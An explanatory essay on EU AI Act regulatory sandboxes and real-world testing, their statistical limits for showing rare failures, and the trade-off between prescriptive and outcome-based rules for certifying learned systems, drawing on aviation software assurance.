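The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under an authority's supervision. The 2026 amendment moved the deadline for setting these up to 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office may also set up a sandbox for systems it supervises directly, with priority access for smaller companies.

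The amendment extends testing in real conditions outside sandboxes to regulated products such as medical devices. Countries may also allow such tests for AI in aircraft, cars and machinery, but they must first set out safeguards and notify the Commission.

A sandbox could help most with the lack of a pass mark. A company that makes a scan reader could agree with the authority on the measure, the threshold and which patients to include before either sees any results. The company would find it harder to choose a favourable test afterwards, and the authority would learn which requirements work in practice. A silent trial inside the sandbox could also show, without putting patients at risk, how the program handles live data.

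Sandboxes are too small to show how often rare failures occur. Even 1,000 uses without a failure would support only the claim that fewer than about three in 1,000 uses fail. The authority must also stay willing to reject a product it has spent months helping to improve.

When a project ends, the authority writes a report that can speed up the conformity assessment but doesn't replace it. The report becomes public only if the company and the authority agree. Keeping trade secrets private is reasonable, but the authority could still publish the test method and the reasons for its threshold so that other companies and researchers could use them.

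### Detailed rules or required outcomes?

A regulator can prescribe how developers must build and test a system, or state the result they must achieve and let them choose the method. Detailed rules treat companies alike and are easier to check, but they can tie developers to old methods. Outcome-based rules can last longer, but a vague goal such as "appropriate accuracy" leaves each assessor to decide what it means. This is a serious weakness when technical experts are scarce.

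Aviation regulators limit how often an aircraft may fail catastrophically, but nobody can fly one for billions of hours to show that a catastrophic software fault is rare enough. Regulators therefore accept detailed development steps as part of the evidence for the software. Those steps are based on decades of experience with ordinary code, and learned components don't yet have a comparable record.

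The FAA has sponsored research on a less prescriptive approach called Overarching Properties, which Paul, Prince and colleagues applied to AI in a 2026 study led by GE. The approach requires developers to show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves as defined, and that anything else in it has no unacceptable effect on safety. Developers can choose their evidence, so they don't have to trace each line of code. But the last property is hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can easily separate the weights it needs from those that might cause unwanted behaviour.

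For learned systems, regulators would do best to set measurable safety outcomes for each use and write detailed rules about the quality of the evidence. For example, they could limit how often a braking system misses an obstacle, require independent test data and specify how to report uncertainty. They would not need to prescribe the type of neural network. Where tests can't show that a system meets the required failure rate, regulators should require a backup or restrict where people can use the system.
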